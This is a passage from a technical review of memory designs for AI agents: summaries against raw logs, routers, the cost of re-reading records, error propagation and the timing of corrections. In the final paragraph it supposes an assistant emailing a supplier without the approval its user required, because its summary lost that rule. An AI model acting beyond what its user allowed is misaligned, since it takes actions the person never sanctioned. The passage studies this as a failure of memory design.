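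On LoCoMo, the router opened raw pages for 39% of questions and caught 72% of the cases that needed them. It is trained to look for gaps, and a wrong entry may not have one. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, the system scored 74.4% with the router, 75.6% with summaries alone and 84.6% with raw pages every time. The router may not have helped because an outdated value looks like a complete answer. It would probably miss a wrong entry such as "Deadline: 14 March" for the same reason.

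Zhu and colleagues also looked at why summaries failed. The information was missing in 41% of failures, and in 29% the summary had replaced it with something vaguer, such as "her home country" for "Sweden". These percentages are approximate because the paper reports 378 failures in one place and 431 in another.

The links between summaries and raw pages were useful. On questions where the agent opened raw pages, it answered 81.7% correctly when it started with the linked pages and 77.5% when it had to search the whole log.

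TierMem can also write what it finds in the raw pages back into its summaries. In a separate test, the researchers ran the same LoCoMo questions three times, updating the summaries between runs. The agent went from answering 932 of the 1,540 questions from summaries to answering 1,245, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5%. Because the questions were repeated, the test doesn't show whether the added facts help with new ones. A second version merged some findings into existing entries. This reintroduces rewriting, but the raw pages remain available to correct any errors this introduces.

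### Other ways to reach the raw text

*MemFit* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a router. Summaries help the software find the right stretch of conversation, but the agent always answers from the original messages. When a fact changes, the store keeps the old statement and the correction as separate dated entries, and the model has to determine which is current.

An agent can also consult the raw records only when a check fails. In *REM* (2026), a coding agent starts with a summary of a related past task. It sees the raw edits and test results from that task only after one of its own checks fails, and only for one turn. Over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 27.6% of 99 tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, and used 17% fewer tokens. The gain is small, but a failed check is a clearer signal to consult the records than a model's guess that its summary is incomplete.

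Simply giving the agent a whole past attempt didn't help in the same tests. Even when the past attempt was the ideal choice, the agent solved 24 of the 99 tasks and used 768,000 tokens per task, about 70% more than without memory. With a summary of that attempt instead, it solved 23 and used 378,000 tokens per task. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference of one task isn't meaningful, but the difference in token use is large.

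### Keeping the attempts and deleting the advice

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested an agent that stores every attempt at a task, with its outcome, but keeps no lasting lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar attempts and either uses them as they are, extracts useful actions from the successes, writes a plan based on the successes, or writes warnings based on the failures. It chooses according to what worked on similar tasks. When the task is over, the agent deletes the advice and keeps the record of what it did.

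The researchers ran three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent had ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round they froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, the final success rates were:

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Past attempts, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Past attempts only | 53.5% |
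| Past attempts and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Past attempts were more useful than stored lessons, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But the agent in the top row also chose how to use its experience for each task, so the table can't show how much it gained from deleting the advice. A second comparison comes closer to showing this, because both versions wrote advice for the current task but only one kept it for later.

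| Model and test | Advice deleted | Advice stored | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 36.0% |

Deleting the advice was better in all four cases, though the benefit varied a lot. Each figure is an average of three runs.

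Wang and colleagues also report that their agent made the fewest model calls, but the difference was small, about 9.3 per task against 9.5 for past attempts alone. Call counts are also a poor measure of token use, since a prompt that contains five past attempts can be very long. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up early. On ScienceWorld, Llama with both attempts and lessons averaged 1.15 calls per task and succeeded 7% of the time.

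Screening lessons before storing them didn't ensure that they helped. On WebShop with Qwen, the lessons-only agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson. But adding the screened lessons to the agent that normally deletes its advice lowered that agent's rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these results.

### Errors that remain in the log

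Wang and colleagues warn that an error can pass from a lesson to an action, from the action to the log, and from the log to a new lesson, even after someone has deleted the original lesson. Their own design is also open to this, because its temporary advice shapes the attempts it stores.

The same could happen with Dana's deadline. Suppose somebody deletes the entry "Deadline: 14 March" and has the model rebuild the summary from the log. The log still contains the assistant's email to the supplier, and a model that treats the email as evidence will put the deadline back.

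Wang and colleagues looked for signs that errors in an agent's stored lessons carry over into new ones. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons written from attempts that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points. This is weak evidence that errors carry over, because the paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group, and difficult tasks could have caused both the old and new lessons to be flagged.

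A rebuild therefore needs the source labels from the raw record, so that the model can give the agent's own statements less weight than what people said and tools returned. The rebuild could also leave out the agent's statements. One of the searches compared in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) covers only the user's turns. That would exclude the assistant's email, but it would also remove context that some of the user's messages depend on. If Dana writes "yes, go ahead", the model needs the assistant's question to know what she agreed to.

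### What re-reading costs when records change

Rebuilding and checking both assume that derived memory is worth having. Chu used a public set of intensive-care data to compare its full cost with that of rereading the current records for every question. In some cases, the hospital's system withdrew a pharmacy record as misfiled after the agent had stored facts from it. In others, the system replaced a drug order with one for twice the strength. The agent then had to list the patient's medication.

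Chu tested three ways to maintain the memory after a document changed. The first stored extracted facts and extracted them again only from that document. The second rebuilt all the facts and summaries. The third, local repair, redid only what depended on the changed document. The cost of each included creating, repairing and using the memory.

In Chu's tests on 20 held-out patients, whose records were only a few hundred tokens long, every form of memory used at least twice as many tokens as re-reading them. Local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many, even though the repair itself took far less work than rebuilding everything. The extracted facts and summaries were longer than the records they came from.

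Reusing the memory helps only if each use costs less than re-reading:

break-even uses = extra fixed cost of memory / tokens saved per use

On short records, memory saved no tokens per use in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, record size and method. In the twelfth, it saved about 12.6 tokens per use but required a fixed 8,213 extra tokens, so it would have taken about 652 uses to offset them.

When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results, vital signs and nursing notes, memory became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of that saving came from missing content, because at the two longest record lengths, 225 of the 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents stopped early at the output limit.

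The medication task didn't need the added documents. When the software showed the agent only the pharmacy records, re-reading them used the fewest tokens of any method at every length. At 10,000 tokens, this used about 5% as many tokens over 20 uses as re-reading everything. So labelling documents by source can save more tokens than summarising them, provided the developer knows which sources a task needs.

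Providers also often charge less for input that a model has recently read. With the Qwen model and the longest records, two of the three forms of memory were still cheaper after 20 uses when repeated input cost half price, but none were when it cost a tenth of the price. Memory may be cheaper again for much longer histories. Chu cites a study by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit in which memory became cheaper after about ten turns with 100,000 tokens of history, even with such a discount.

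### Whether re-reading gave better answers

Chu's evidence on accuracy is less clear. In the first replacement test, on 13 patients, both models used the new dose every time when they re-read the records, but for only 8 or 9 patients when they used rebuilt or locally repaired memory. However, re-reading led them to omit other drugs more often. Re-reading produced a list with the new dose and all the patient's other drugs for 9 patients with one model and 10 with the other, compared with 8 and 7 for local repair.

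In all 18 cases where the model missed a dose after its memory was repaired or rebuilt, the correct dose was in the text it was given. The model still left the drug out of its answer, so a cleaner memory could not have prevented these errors.

None of the four main tests in the planned follow-up reached statistical significance, but they covered only 8 or 11 patients each, too few to rule out a real advantage for re-reading. Two of the tests had p = 0.0625, which is the result when the methods disagree in four cases and re-reading does better in all four. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, so their tendency to overlook a line in the prompt may not carry over to current agents.

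No method listed a withdrawn drug in any of 288 answers. In every pipeline, the software had already removed the withdrawn record or everything derived from it, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. In the replacement test, when that step was skipped and old entries stayed in use, neither model gave the new dose for any of the 13 patients, and each gave the old dose for eight.

### Early corrections worked better than late ones

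An agent that can make only a few checks has to decide when to make them. Chen and colleagues tested the timing in the loop where an agent answers one question 150 times and stores each answer. The store again started with nine false records out of ten. At a fixed number of steps, the software stored the true answer instead of the agent's. These steps came at the start, at even intervals or at the end.

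The table shows the share of runs that ended with a mostly false store. Without any true answers from outside, it was 47%.

| True answers supplied | At the start | Evenly spaced | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Early corrections worked best with every budget. Giving five true answers at the start worked better than giving 45 at the end, and the claim that timing matters more than the share of verified records is based on this result.

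Part of the reason is that adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n / (n + 1), so each correction lowers that share more while the store is small. If 9 of 10 records are false, storing 15 true answers right away lowers the false share to 9 out of 25, or 36%. The agent then reads mostly true records and is more likely to add true ones. If it instead stores 135 false answers before the 15 true ones, 144 of its 160 records are false, or 90%.

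Each cell in the table comes from only 15 runs, so one run moves a figure by about 7 points. The order held when the researchers repeated the 15-answer test with 220 runs for each schedule. However, they had predicted that fifteen early corrections would give a benefit of at least 33 percentage points, and they measured 27.

The experiment also selected records at random. If a search kept returning the same eight records, the agent might never read the corrections. The software only added true records and did not delete false ones, as a developer who finds them can.

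Still, the result suggests checking a new entry soon after the agent writes it. On the day of the meeting, the assistant would have to correct one entry about Dana's deadline. A few weeks later, it would also have to find the booking, the email and its answer to the colleague.

### When the log doesn't help

The log, like a label, can't correct a mistake Dana made before she spoke. The log may also be wrong. If transcription software recorded "fourteenth" as "fortieth", every rebuild will restore that error, and only the audio can correct it.

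Logs can also contain more private information than summaries. A meeting transcript may include someone's illness or salary, which a note about the deadline leaves out. Lam and colleagues warn that agents with several users may retrieve one person's memories for another, and a complete log gives such an agent more to leak. A log that can't be changed also conflicts with deletion requests. Hiding a withdrawn medical record from the agent may keep its answers correct, but if the record belongs to another patient, the hospital may have to erase it and everything derived from it.

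A long log may confuse the model even when it fits in the context window. *ChronoMem* (2026) tested an agent on returning to an earlier state of its memory and summarising it. Restoring a saved copy of that state worked better than giving the model the full history or telling it to ignore later events. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, summaries made from the saved copy scored 0.25 for overlap with a reference summary, against 0.21 for the best method without one. A developer may therefore want to keep dated versions of the memory as well as the log.

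Finally, the agent may never open the log. Saving the full history to disk before compaction did not raise scores on long tasks, and TierMem's router missed more than a quarter of the questions that needed raw pages. A dropped instruction is even harder to catch. If a summary has lost Dana's rule against emailing suppliers without her approval, there is no entry to check and no obvious gap for a router to detect. Sending the email produces no error, so no failed check will prompt the assistant to return to the log either. Rebuilding the summary from the log before the email was sent might have restored the rule, if the model had included it.
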